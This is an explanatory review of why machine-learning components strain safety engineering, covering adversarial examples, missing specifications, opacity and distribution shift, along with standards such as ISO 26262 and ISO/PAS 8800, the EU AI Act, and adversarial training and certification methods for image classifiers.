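# Four design-stage hazards of machine learning in safety-critical systems: small input changes, missing specifications, opacity and distribution shift

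## Why learned components do not fit ordinary safety engineering

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, car brakes, railway signals, ventilators and reactor shutdown systems. Engineers have spent decades refining strict methods for building these systems, and in some industries accidents are now very rare. At the 2022 accident rate, a person could take a commercial jet every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident, according to industry figures cited in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

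In machine learning, developers collect examples and run a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the software's outputs match the examples. The result is a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Carmakers use learned components to find pedestrians in camera images, and hospitals use them to identify patients whose condition may soon worsen.

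Safety engineering presupposes that a component has a written specification, that reviewers can trace the implementation to it, and that tests can show whether the two agree. A learned component meets none of these expectations fully. The technical literature usually describes the trouble as four hazards: tiny changes to an input can flip the output, no formal specification of the behaviour exists, reviewers cannot make sense of the internals, and the training data may not match the conditions of use. (A hazard, in safety engineering, is a potential source of harm. Here the word also covers a property of a learned component that can lead to harm.)

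### How engineers build a safety-critical component

Ordinary safety engineering starts with possible harms and works towards the code. In a hazard analysis, engineers list what could go wrong and who could get hurt. They then estimate the risk, which combines how often a harm would occur with how severe it would be, and compare it with the tolerable risk, the level society accepts for that kind of system in that setting. Where the risk is too high, they add safeguards and write a safety requirement stating what each one must achieve.

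An airbag that fires on an open road can cause a crash, so the top-level requirement, or safety goal, for an airbag controller might be that the airbag never fires without a collision. Engineers refine this goal into a technical requirement that two independent sensors must both register a sharp deceleration. They then write a software specification, which is a statement of what a component must do, precise enough to check the component against it. In this case, the controller must fire the airbag only if both readings exceed a stated threshold for a stated number of milliseconds. A programmer turns the specification into a few lines of code. A reviewer can later find the line that compares the readings with the threshold and trace it back to the safety goal. This is an example of what engineers call traceability, the ability to follow each safety requirement to the part of the implementation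 that meets it, and back.

Engineers usually draw the process as a V, called the V-model. The left arm descends from the safety requirements through the software architecture (which modules exist and what data they exchange) to the design of each unit. The code sits at the bottom. The right arm rises through the tests, each level opposite the step it checks. Unit tests compare the code with the unit design, integration tests compare the assembled modules with the architecture, and a final round of tests compares the whole software with the safety requirements. Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that the system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that the specified system suits its purpose. The layout is also meant to save money, because a mistake in the requirements costs far more to fix once the code exists.

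IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, sets out this way of working, and several industries have their own versions, including DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for the electronics of road vehicles. ISO 26262 assigns each safety requirement an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ASIL A for the lowest risk to ASIL D for the highest, and the level determines which techniques developers should use. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reduces the standard's logic to the principle that if developers work with adequate rigour, the remaining risk from software failure falls to an acceptable level. The standard therefore relies mainly on the rigour of the process rather than on measuring how often the software fails. Developers document that rigour in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence,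 that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

ISO 26262 deals only with malfunctions, such as a dead sensor or a programming error. But a camera system that works as designed can still fail to detect a pedestrian in fog. A companion standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", addresses such hazards by covering performance limits and foreseeable misuse. Learned components fall largely under this second standard, because a network that misclassifies an image has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. Salay and Czarnecki noted that the draft of ISO 21448 dealt with performance limits in the hazard analysis and in vehicle-level testing, but had no counterpart to the detailed software requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262.

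### How training works

Most of the components in question come from supervised learning. Developers gather inputs, for instance street images, and people attach the right answer, or label, to each one: "pedestrian", "cyclist", "empty road". The model is a mathematical function *h* with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. In a deep neural network, a model made of many layers of simple computing units, these run into the millions or billions. A loss function *L* scores each answer, with zero for a perfect one and higher values for worse ones. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce the average loss over the *m* training examples:

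$$R_{\text{emp}}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(h(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the *i*-th input and $y_i$ its label. What developers actually want is a low loss on inputs that nobody has collected yet. This quantity is the true risk, the expected loss over the whole distribution *D* that produces inputs and labels:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(h(x),\, y)\big]$$

Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows *D*. Developers estimate it. They set part of the data aside before training, run the finished model on that part, and calculate the share of wrong answers, called the test error.

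The estimate assumes that training examples, test examples and later inputs are all drawn independently from the same distribution, an assumption textbooks abbreviate as "i.i.d." If this holds, the average loss over the examples approaches the true risk as the number of examples grows, and statisticians can bound the difference. If it does not hold, the test error measures performance on the test set but indicates little about performance elsewhere. The National Academies committee remarks that the available statistical guarantees depend on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

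### The four hazards

A learned component can produce the right output for one input and the wrong output for another that a person could not tell apart from the first. An input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. In one well-known case, an image classifier labeled a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich after a faint pattern was added to it. Noise and dirt on a sensor can also degrade a model's performance without an attacker.

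Another problem is that engineers cannot write a full specification for some tasks. They can state when an airbag should fire, but they cannot describe what a pedestrian looks like in terms that a tester could check against the pixels of an image, so training examples have to stand in for the rule. The component may then learn something else from those examples. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A difference between what the designers wanted and what the trained component does is called a specification mismatch.

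A component is opaque when a reviewer cannot tell from its internals why it gives its outputs. The program that runs a neural network is short and readable, but the parameters determine the network's behaviour, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement as the airbag's threshold does. Reviewers can therefore trace a requirement to the component but no further.

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the system encounters in use. The National Academies committee distinguishes three causes. The training data may leave out part of the operational design domain, the conditions such as roads, weather and speeds for which designers intend the system. Developers may have trained the model on simulated scenes because real ones were too rare or too dangerous to collect. Or the mix of cases may change. Training tends to lower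 overall error by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases, so the error rate rises when those cases become common. This can happen when a model from a university hospital is used for rural patients.

All four hazards arise at the design stage, from the developers' choice of data, model and loss function. Hardware faults, such as a broken wire, occur more or less at random during service, so a second identical unit gives good protection because the two seldom fail together. A second copy of the same neural network gives no such protection, because it makes the same mistake on the same image. Distribution shift fits the design-stage label least well, since the world can change after release while the component stays the same. Even then, how the component reacts depends on earlier decisions, as does whether it has a runtime monitor (a mechanism that watches the component in use and triggers a safe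 response when its output looks untrustworthy).

### Where the list comes from

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016), an early attempt from IBM's research laboratory to join safety engineering and machine learning, defined safety as the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that could in principle be gathered, and it leaves the probabilities wholly or partly unknown. Varshney argues that ordinary training reduces only risk.

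The reasons follow from the formulas above. The training examples may come from a different distribution than the one in use, and sometimes nobody can determine which distribution they came from. Even if the distribution is right, the training set may contain no examples from its rarest regions, where the model's output then reflects only the assumptions built into its mathematical form. A low average loss is also little assurance when a clinic will use the model on only a handful of patients. Finally, the loss function compares a prediction with a label and does not account for harm to people, so it can assign the same loss to mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian as to mistaking a cyclist for empty road.

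Varshney then took four general strategies from the engineering literature and looked for their equivalents in machine learning. The first is inherently safe design, which removes the hazard altogether, as when an airship's builders do without hydrogen. Its equivalent is a model simple enough for people to read, built only on features that have a causal link to the outcome. Safety reserves correspond to the extra strength of a beam. Writing θ for the unknown conditions and $R^*(\theta)$ for the lowest risk achievable if they were known, a developer looks for the model *h* that keeps the worst shortfall small:

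$$\min_h \max_\theta \big[R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big]$$

An electrical fuse is an example of safe fail. The machine learning equivalent is the "reject option", in which the model gives no answer and a person takes over. Procedural safeguards include audits, training, warnings and the publication of data.

Varshney identified a weakness in the reject option. It normally triggers when an input lies close to the boundary between two classes, because distance from the boundary is treated as confidence. Where there are no training examples, the boundary is arbitrary and distance from it is meaningless, so the model can accept a strange input with high confidence. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), a longer version of the argument, added two further limits. Handing over to a person works only if there is time, and when there are only milliseconds to act, the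 best available response is an orderly automatic stop. An explanation constructed afterwards for an opaque model does not count as inherently safe design, because it is not the rule that the model uses.

A year after Varshney's statistical analysis, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined how much of the standard a learned component could satisfy. Part 6 of the standard lists 75 software techniques, of which 34 apply to a single unit and the rest to the architecture. The paper sorts the 34 into three groups. Some carry over unchanged, mostly because they treat the component as a closed box. Testers can probe boundary values, for example, without knowing what is inside. Others need adapting, such as the walkthrough, in which colleagues read through the code together. About 40 percent, or some 14 techniques, do not apply at all because they concern the text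 of a program. A rule against using one variable name for two purposes, for instance, has no meaning for a neural network. About 60 percent are therefore usable with or without changes, but among the techniques that the standard highly recommends, those that carry over unchanged belong mostly to the lower ASIL grades, where the risk is lowest.

The more serious problem was in the left arm of the V, where ISO 26262 assumes that developers specify a component completely and verify each refinement against the step before. A training set cannot serve as the specification because it is a finite list of cases, while a specification covers every input, including those nobody has thought of. Training does not count as verification either, because it makes the model agree with its examples by construction. Salay and colleagues took up an argument from earlier work on driver assistance that perception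 may be impossible to specify in principle, because human categories such as "pedestrian" rest partly on examples and only partly on rules. If that is right, banning learned components would rule out the perception function without supplying the missing specification.

The researchers argued that engineers can still trace a requirement such as "identify pedestrians" to a hazard, even if they cannot define its terms, and can specify what the data must contain. They can also use partial rules, such as having a detector discard any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. For high-risk functions, the researchers doubted that better data alone would ever be enough, and recommended redundant recognisers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them signals a possible error. They also advised against "end-to-end" designs, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly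 into steering commands, because these leave no stable set of smaller components to examine.

Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 report put numbers on two of the obstacles. They gave each of the standard's verification and testing methods a weight *R*, 2 if the standard highly recommends it and 1 if it merely recommends it, and computed the share of the total weight that survives when something is missing:

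$$S = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m)}{\sum_m R(m)}$$

*C*(*m*) is 1 if method *m* still works and 0 if it does not. A category with one highly recommended method that still works and two recommended ones that fail would score 2/4, or 0.5. On average over the four ASIL grades, a component with readable internals but no specification scores 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. A component with a specification but unreadable internals scores 0.26 and 0.97. A missing specification lowers both scores by about half, while opacity lowers the verification score by about three quarters and the testing score hardly at all. These scores depend on the researchers' judgement of which methods still work, and they did not score a component that lacks both a specification and readable internals, as a pedestrian detector does. Still, the scores suggest that the hazards are not interchangeable, and that an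 opaque component with a good specification is in a much better position than its opacity alone would imply.

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019), a paper from the car parts supplier DENSO, identifies four things that these systems lack: a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness. For the first two, it proposes treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. In its worked example, fine days make up 40 percent of the test data and rainy nights 10 percent. The detector must recognise 90 percent of pedestrians and 80 percent of vehicles by day, and 85 percent of both by night. These numbers only illustrate the format. The advantage of the proposal is that engineers must commit to an assumed environment before they collect any data. In common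 practice, they split one dataset into training and test parts, which then resemble each other whether or not they resemble real road conditions.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) contains the list closest to this report's four hazards, and *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) repeats it in more general terms. Both papers came largely from researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They list five open challenges: design specification, implementation transparency, testing and verification, performance and robustness, and run-time monitoring. According to the papers, methods for explaining a network's outputs exist, but nobody has proved them complete enough for traceability, and in practice designers use them to improve the network rather than to support a safety assessment.

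| List | Small input changes | Missing specification | Opacity | Distribution shift | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varshney, 2016 | Absent | Loss function ignores human cost | Readable models as inherently safe design | Training data from another distribution | Written specifications, deliberate input changes |
| Salay and colleagues, 2017 | Not a separate item | Training set in place of a specification | "Non-transparency" | Training set may not represent use | Small input changes, change over time |
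| Kuwajima and colleagues, 2019 | Lack of robustness | Lack of requirements and of design specification | Lack of interpretability | Part of the missing requirements specification | Shift as a problem of its own |
| Mohseni and colleagues, 2020 and 2021 | Under performance and robustness | Design specification | Implementation transparency | Under performance and robustness | Safety of the system as a whole |

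The usual four hazards are properties of the component. They leave out two of the five challenges, testing and run-time monitoring, which are activities that the hazards obstruct. They also leave out the danger, raised by Salay and colleagues, that drivers who overrate the automation will stop paying attention. This danger requires no malfunction, and inspecting the network would not reveal it.

Researchers also disagree about whether adversarial examples belong on a list of safety hazards. In 2020 Mohseni and colleagues classed deliberate attacks as a security problem, because an attacker exploits a weakness, whereas a safety hazard arises without one. A year later they kept the distinction but reviewed the defences anyway. The case for including adversarial examples holds even if attacks are rare. If a change too small to see can change a model's answer, then a correct answer on a test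 image is poor evidence about nearly identical images. This matters because engineers have to rely on testing when specification and inspection fail.

### The National Academies report

The National Academies committee's study describes knowledge and practice up to the end of 2024. The best image classifier it cites, a 2019 model, correctly labels 97.0 percent of the pictures in the ImageNet benchmark, while safety-critical systems are commonly expected to have an error rate of one in a billion. The committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap by themselves.

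The comparison is loose because accuracy is a share of images, while failure targets of this kind usually count failures per hour of operation. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, and a model with a 3 percent error rate would mislabel about 3,240 of them. A system can tolerate many of these errors by comparing successive images, although the model tends to make the same mistakes on successive images. The impossibility of closing the gap by testing matters more than its size. If a model makes no error on *n* independent test images, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To demonstrate an error rate below one in a billion, the model would have to label about three billion such images without an error, all drawn from the distribution it will meet in use.

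The National Academies committee's answer was to have the system provide what the learned component cannot, for instance with radar and lidar that still work when the camera fails, or with a component that reports its own uncertainty so that the vehicle can slow down. The committee also restated the specification problem, writing that "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples". Salay and Czarnecki had argued earlier that a training set is no adequate substitute for a specification. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the committee concedes that such a specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on a form of smoothness, in which an input between known examples should get an answer between their labels. Adversarial examples show directly that this smoothness can fail.

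If data is the specification, it needs the same discipline that engineers used to apply to written specifications. The committee reworked the V-model accordingly. On the left arm, engineers divide the operational domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and state how much data each scenario needs and how that data must vary. They train on increasing amounts of data and plot the accuracy to estimate how much more they need to reach a given target. On the right arm, a separate team collects its own data and measures the error rate for each scenario, so that good performance on common cases cannot hide bad performance on rare ones.

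Each component should have a detector for novel inputs, but this step is hard to treat in the same way. Developers who manage to collect novel inputs will normally train on them, after which the inputs are no longer novel. The committee accepts that the validity of the whole exercise therefore depends on the training data having varied in every way that matters, and that nobody can check this before deployment.

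### Standards and law in 2026

Standards bodies have begun to document some of this. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It classifies uses by AI's role and technologies by how well existing standards fit them. Existing standards such as ISO 26262 are sufficient for Class I technologies, the easiest class.

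A technical report only provides information. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would set requirements for the same three cases, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The ISO/IEC project record shows that the part with worked examples was still a committee draft when voting on it closed in April 2026.

The main document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a "publicly available specification" that ISO published in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. It also contains a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, work that Salay and colleagues began seven years earlier.

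The document centres on a causal model that links root causes in the making of an AI system to insufficient outputs, and these outputs to undesired vehicle behaviour. For example, a shortage of night-time images could cause a pedestrian detector to miss a person, so that the vehicle fails to brake. Developers use the model to derive safety requirements and measures against each kind of cause. Uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for the document to set detailed requirements for every product, so it gives principles for a safety argument that each project has to construct for itself. This leaves a great deal to the judgement of whoever assesses the argument.

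None of these documents has had a new edition in 2026. ISO lists the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, and in March 2026 it abandoned a proposal for a second part with general requirements. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains in force. ISO's project record for *Road vehicles — Functional safety* still listed its successor as a working draft in March. The consultancy Omnex expects the new edition of ISO 26262 in the second quarter of 2028 and a formal draft of the revised ISO 21448 at the end of that year (*Automotive Standards Update*, 2026). It lists the validation of machine learning, including training data and drift, among the gaps the ISO 26262 committees have yet to close.

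The EU's AI Act of 2024 also addresses these properties. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, including against adversarial examples, to be trained on sufficiently representative data, and to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them, mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and critical infrastructure have until 2 December 2027, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

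This timetable mostly does not apply to cars and civil aircraft. The Act lists them in Section B of its Annex I, and its high-risk duties do not apply directly to products on that list. Instead, the Commission must take those duties into account when it writes the rules for each sector. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to the same list, and the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the Commission must carry the high-risk requirements over into machinery law. A hospital's diagnostic device will therefore be directly subject to the Act's accuracy and robustness duties from August 2028, while a car's pedestrian detector will be subject to whatever version of them the vehicle regulations adopt.

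## How tiny changes flip an image classifier

### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, produced the school bus that a network took for an ostrich. They treated the hunt for a wrong answer as an optimisation problem. Given an image *x* with *n* pixel values and a wrong label *t*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that makes the network *h* answer *t*:

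$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x+r)=t,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^n$$

The last condition keeps every pixel value within the valid brightness range. Training a network means following the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The attack holds the parameters fixed and follows the gradient for the pixels instead. On ImageNet photographs, the resulting changes were too small for people to see.

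On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still classified 51 percent of images correctly after researchers added heavy random noise, but none after they made much smaller, deliberately chosen changes. Images altered to fool one network also often fooled others that had a different architecture or had learned from a different part of the data. An attacker can therefore often use a substitute network to create these images, without access to the network under attack. This also weakens the redundancy that Salay and colleagues recommended, because both recognisers may make the same mistake on the same altered image.

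In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that small input changes can flip a classifier because deep networks are too linear. Designers choose building blocks that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train, and the output of a linear function with many inputs can change a lot when each input changes a little. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting.

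If that is right, an attacker needs no elaborate search. One gradient calculation shows whether raising each pixel value would increase the loss, and the attacker then moves every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(h(x),y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method and tried it on GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time. The network correctly classified a photograph of a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, it classified the altered photograph as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

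The model's high confidence is as troublesome as the wrong label, because it means Varshney's reject option would not have caught the error. The model gave "gibbon" a much higher confidence than it had given "panda". On MNIST, one of the networks in the same study misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. The changes there were much larger, up to a quarter of the brightness range, and were visible, but a reader could still make out the digits.

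### Why random tests miss the worst case

Take the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Its score is $w\cdot x=\sum_i w_i x_i$. Suppose that no input may change by more than ε. An attacker who knows the weights raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the rest, so that every term pushes the score the same way:

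$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

Now let a coin toss decide the direction for each input. Most of the terms cancel. The average change in the score is zero, and its standard deviation is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} \;=\; \varepsilon\|w\|_2$$

If all the weights have the same size *m*, the worst case is ε*mn* and the typical random case is ε*m*√*n*, so the worst case is √*n* times as large. Image classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 inputs, which makes the worst case about 388 times as large as the typical random case.

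A tester who tries a million random patterns can expect the most damaging one to move the score by about five standard deviations, or 1.3 percent of the worst case. The chance that a single random pattern reaches even a tenth of the worst case is below one in 10³²⁶. Real weights are unequal, and the worst case shrinks relative to the standard deviation as the weights concentrate on fewer inputs. If only 1 percent of the inputs counted, all equally, the worst case would be about 39 standard deviations, still far beyond the reach of random trials.

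Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case by training a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 percent on unaltered images and rose to 99 percent on images changed by the sign method, which for a linear classifier gives exactly the worst change within the limit. They also added random noise while training a deep network, hoping it would learn to ignore small changes. Its error rate on adversarial examples stayed between 86 and 90 percent, about the same as without the noise.

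A safety engineer can therefore learn very little from a test with simulated sensor noise beyond how the network handles sensor noise. A camera's electronic noise almost never lines up with a network's weights, so a network can pass every noise test and still misclassify an image very close to each test image.

### Three explanations

The linear account explains how many faint changes add up to a large one. It also fits the findings that the one-step attack works on many kinds of network and that plain linear models are vulnerable. But it does not explain why training produces weights that make a network so vulnerable. Linearity cannot be the whole cause, because networks made from the same nearly linear parts can be far more resistant when trained on different data or with a different loss.

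A second family of explanations starts from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where even a small region of errors is close to almost every point. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each of an image's 150,528 inputs, and a classifier gets 1 percent of the noisy copies wrong. A standard theorem about Gaussian distributions implies that at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. By comparison, the noise itself moves each copy about 388σ from the original image. On this view, any classifier with a modest error rate on noisy images will have adversarial examples, so they require no special defect in neural networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues for a similarly general conclusion about convolutional networks, the classic design for image recognition.

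The geometric account predicts too little. Natural photographs do not form anything like a Gaussian cloud, and human vision copes with images of the same dimension. A theorem about most networks also does not explain why two separately trained networks would fail on the same altered image.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an explanation that does. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labeled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change:

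$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Here Δ is the set of permitted changes. The shape of an ear satisfies both conditions, but a faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats may satisfy only the first. Ordinary training reinforces any feature that helps predict the label, so the network learns both. An attacker can then alter the texture so that it indicates the wrong label.

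To test this, the researchers took CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. They chose a wrong class for each training picture, altered the picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, every picture in the new collection looks mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new network only on this collection and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

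When the wrong classes were picked at random, the new network scored 63.3 percent, against 95.3 percent for a network trained on the original data and 10 percent for guessing. In a harsher version, all images of a given class got the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes from these images would label real dogs as cats and get nearly everything wrong. The new network got 43.7 percent right, which it could do only by using the faint patterns that the alterations had introduced. On a restricted version of ImageNet, it scored 87.9 percent with the random labels and 64.4 percent in the harsher version.

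Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, starting with a network that already had good robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly even after the strongest tested change within a stated size limit. They rebuilt the training pictures to contain, as nearly as possible, only the features that this network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures then produced a network with substantial robust accuracy. The architecture and training method were standard, so the robustness must have come from the data.

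The same idea explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since separate networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar fragile features. The researchers used one network to build the mislabeled pictures, then trained five architectures on them. The first network's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from these pictures.

The main limit of this account, which the researchers concede, is that it does not explain all adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that contain no useful features, do not transfer, and leave a new network trained on them with nothing learned, so at least some adversarial examples have other causes. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers also dispute what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether they belong to the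 objects in the picture or are closer to artefacts of the way the data reach the machine. It also cites experiments in which people guessed the machine's label for some kinds of adversarial image well above chance, so the distinction between human and machine features may not be sharp. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines the features across several training methods, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had looked only at supervised learning, and rejects the idea that they are real.

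The three accounts are largely compatible. Linearity explains how small changes accumulate, geometry describes how near the errors are, and the feature account, which has the best experimental support, explains why training picks the weights it does. The feature account also connects this hazard with missing specifications. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network that mistakes a slightly altered image of a panda for a gibbon is applying a rule that worked well on its training data but that its designers never intended. Ordinary test images do not reveal this specification mismatch because the rule works on them too.

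### Adversarial training

The most direct remedy is to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted each original image and a version altered by their sign method equally in the loss, and recomputed the altered images as the network changed. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, but when the improved network failed, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4 percent.

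*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) turned the idea into a single objective. Writing θ for the network's parameters, developers look for

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The notation $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$ means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the most harmful change to each image, and the outer minimum represents the developer, who adjusts the parameters to counter it. Varshney used a formula of the same form for safety reserves, with unknown conditions in place of the attacker's change.

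Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any pixel value that has changed by more than ε back to the limit, and repeats. Developers then update the parameters using the result as if it were an ordinary training image. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst alteration is a valid direction of improvement on the combined problem, even though changing the parameters also changes which alteration is worst.

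With ten inner steps, a common choice, each update needs about eleven gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training. Developers must also choose ε and the kind of change in advance, and the training gives no assurance about any other kind. The feature account predicts that if fragile features help to classify ordinary images, a network that has learned not to use them will be less accurate on those images.

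### Why early defences failed

Researchers proposed many other defences in these years, and most of those that relied on heuristics later failed against stronger attacks. Usually the defence had blocked the attacks used to test it without fixing the network's weakness. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before the network receives the image. Tiny changes then have no effect until they cross a rounding threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that follows the gradient fails. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. Small changes that cause wrong answers still exist, and an attacker can find them by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation, by attacking a substitute network and relying on transfer, or by trying out changes and watching the output.

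A defence can mask, or obfuscate, gradients by accident. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe one example, k-WTA, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. This defence kept only the strongest signals inside the network, and it looked effective until other researchers traced part of its success to obfuscated gradients. Even TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that balances errors on original and altered images, can mask gradients under some settings, according to *Auto-ART* (2026).

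A test that finds no adversarial example shows only that one particular attack failed. For years, the people who designed a defence usually ran the attacks on it too. They chose the number of steps, the step size and the loss function, and a poor choice of any of these made the defence look better.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein removed those choices with AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with the same settings for every model and dataset. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They use different loss functions so that a network's extreme confidence in its answers does not stall both. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and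 keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not protect against it.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four attacks. This rule matters because two attacks that each fool a model on 40 percent of the images may not fool it on the same ones. Croce and Hein also found that some of the four attacks failed badly on certain models, but they found no model on which all four did. According to *Auto-ART*, when they retested more than 50 published defences, the true robust accuracy was often more than ten percentage points below the original claim.

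The measured benefit of a defence can still depend heavily on the attack used to test it. In a recent example, Gonçalves and colleagues add a small module that weakens some of the internal signals of an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels in each pixel value, the module raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.12 to 58.66 percent, a gain of 9.5 points. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose by only 3 points, from 44.28 to 47.28 percent. Two older modules in the same comparison, CAS and CIFS, improved accuracy under PGD but slightly reduced it under AutoAttack.

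RobustBench, a public leaderboard, publishes AutoAttack results for defended models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that it also lists each model's best known robust accuracy, because other attacks may succeed where AutoAttack fails. A robust accuracy on RobustBench is therefore an upper limit that a better attack could lower. AutoAttack and RobustBench are still the standard way to measure robustness, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026).

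### A guarantee from random noise

A certificate avoids this uncertainty by ruling out every attack within a stated distance, including attacks not yet invented. Randomised smoothing was the first such method to work at the scale of ImageNet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The method wraps an existing classifier *f* in a new one, *g*. To classify an image, *g* makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs *f* on all of them and returns the most frequent answer:

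$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the top answer and $p_B$ an upper bound on that of any other. Then no change to the image with a Euclidean length below *R* can alter the answer of *g*, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

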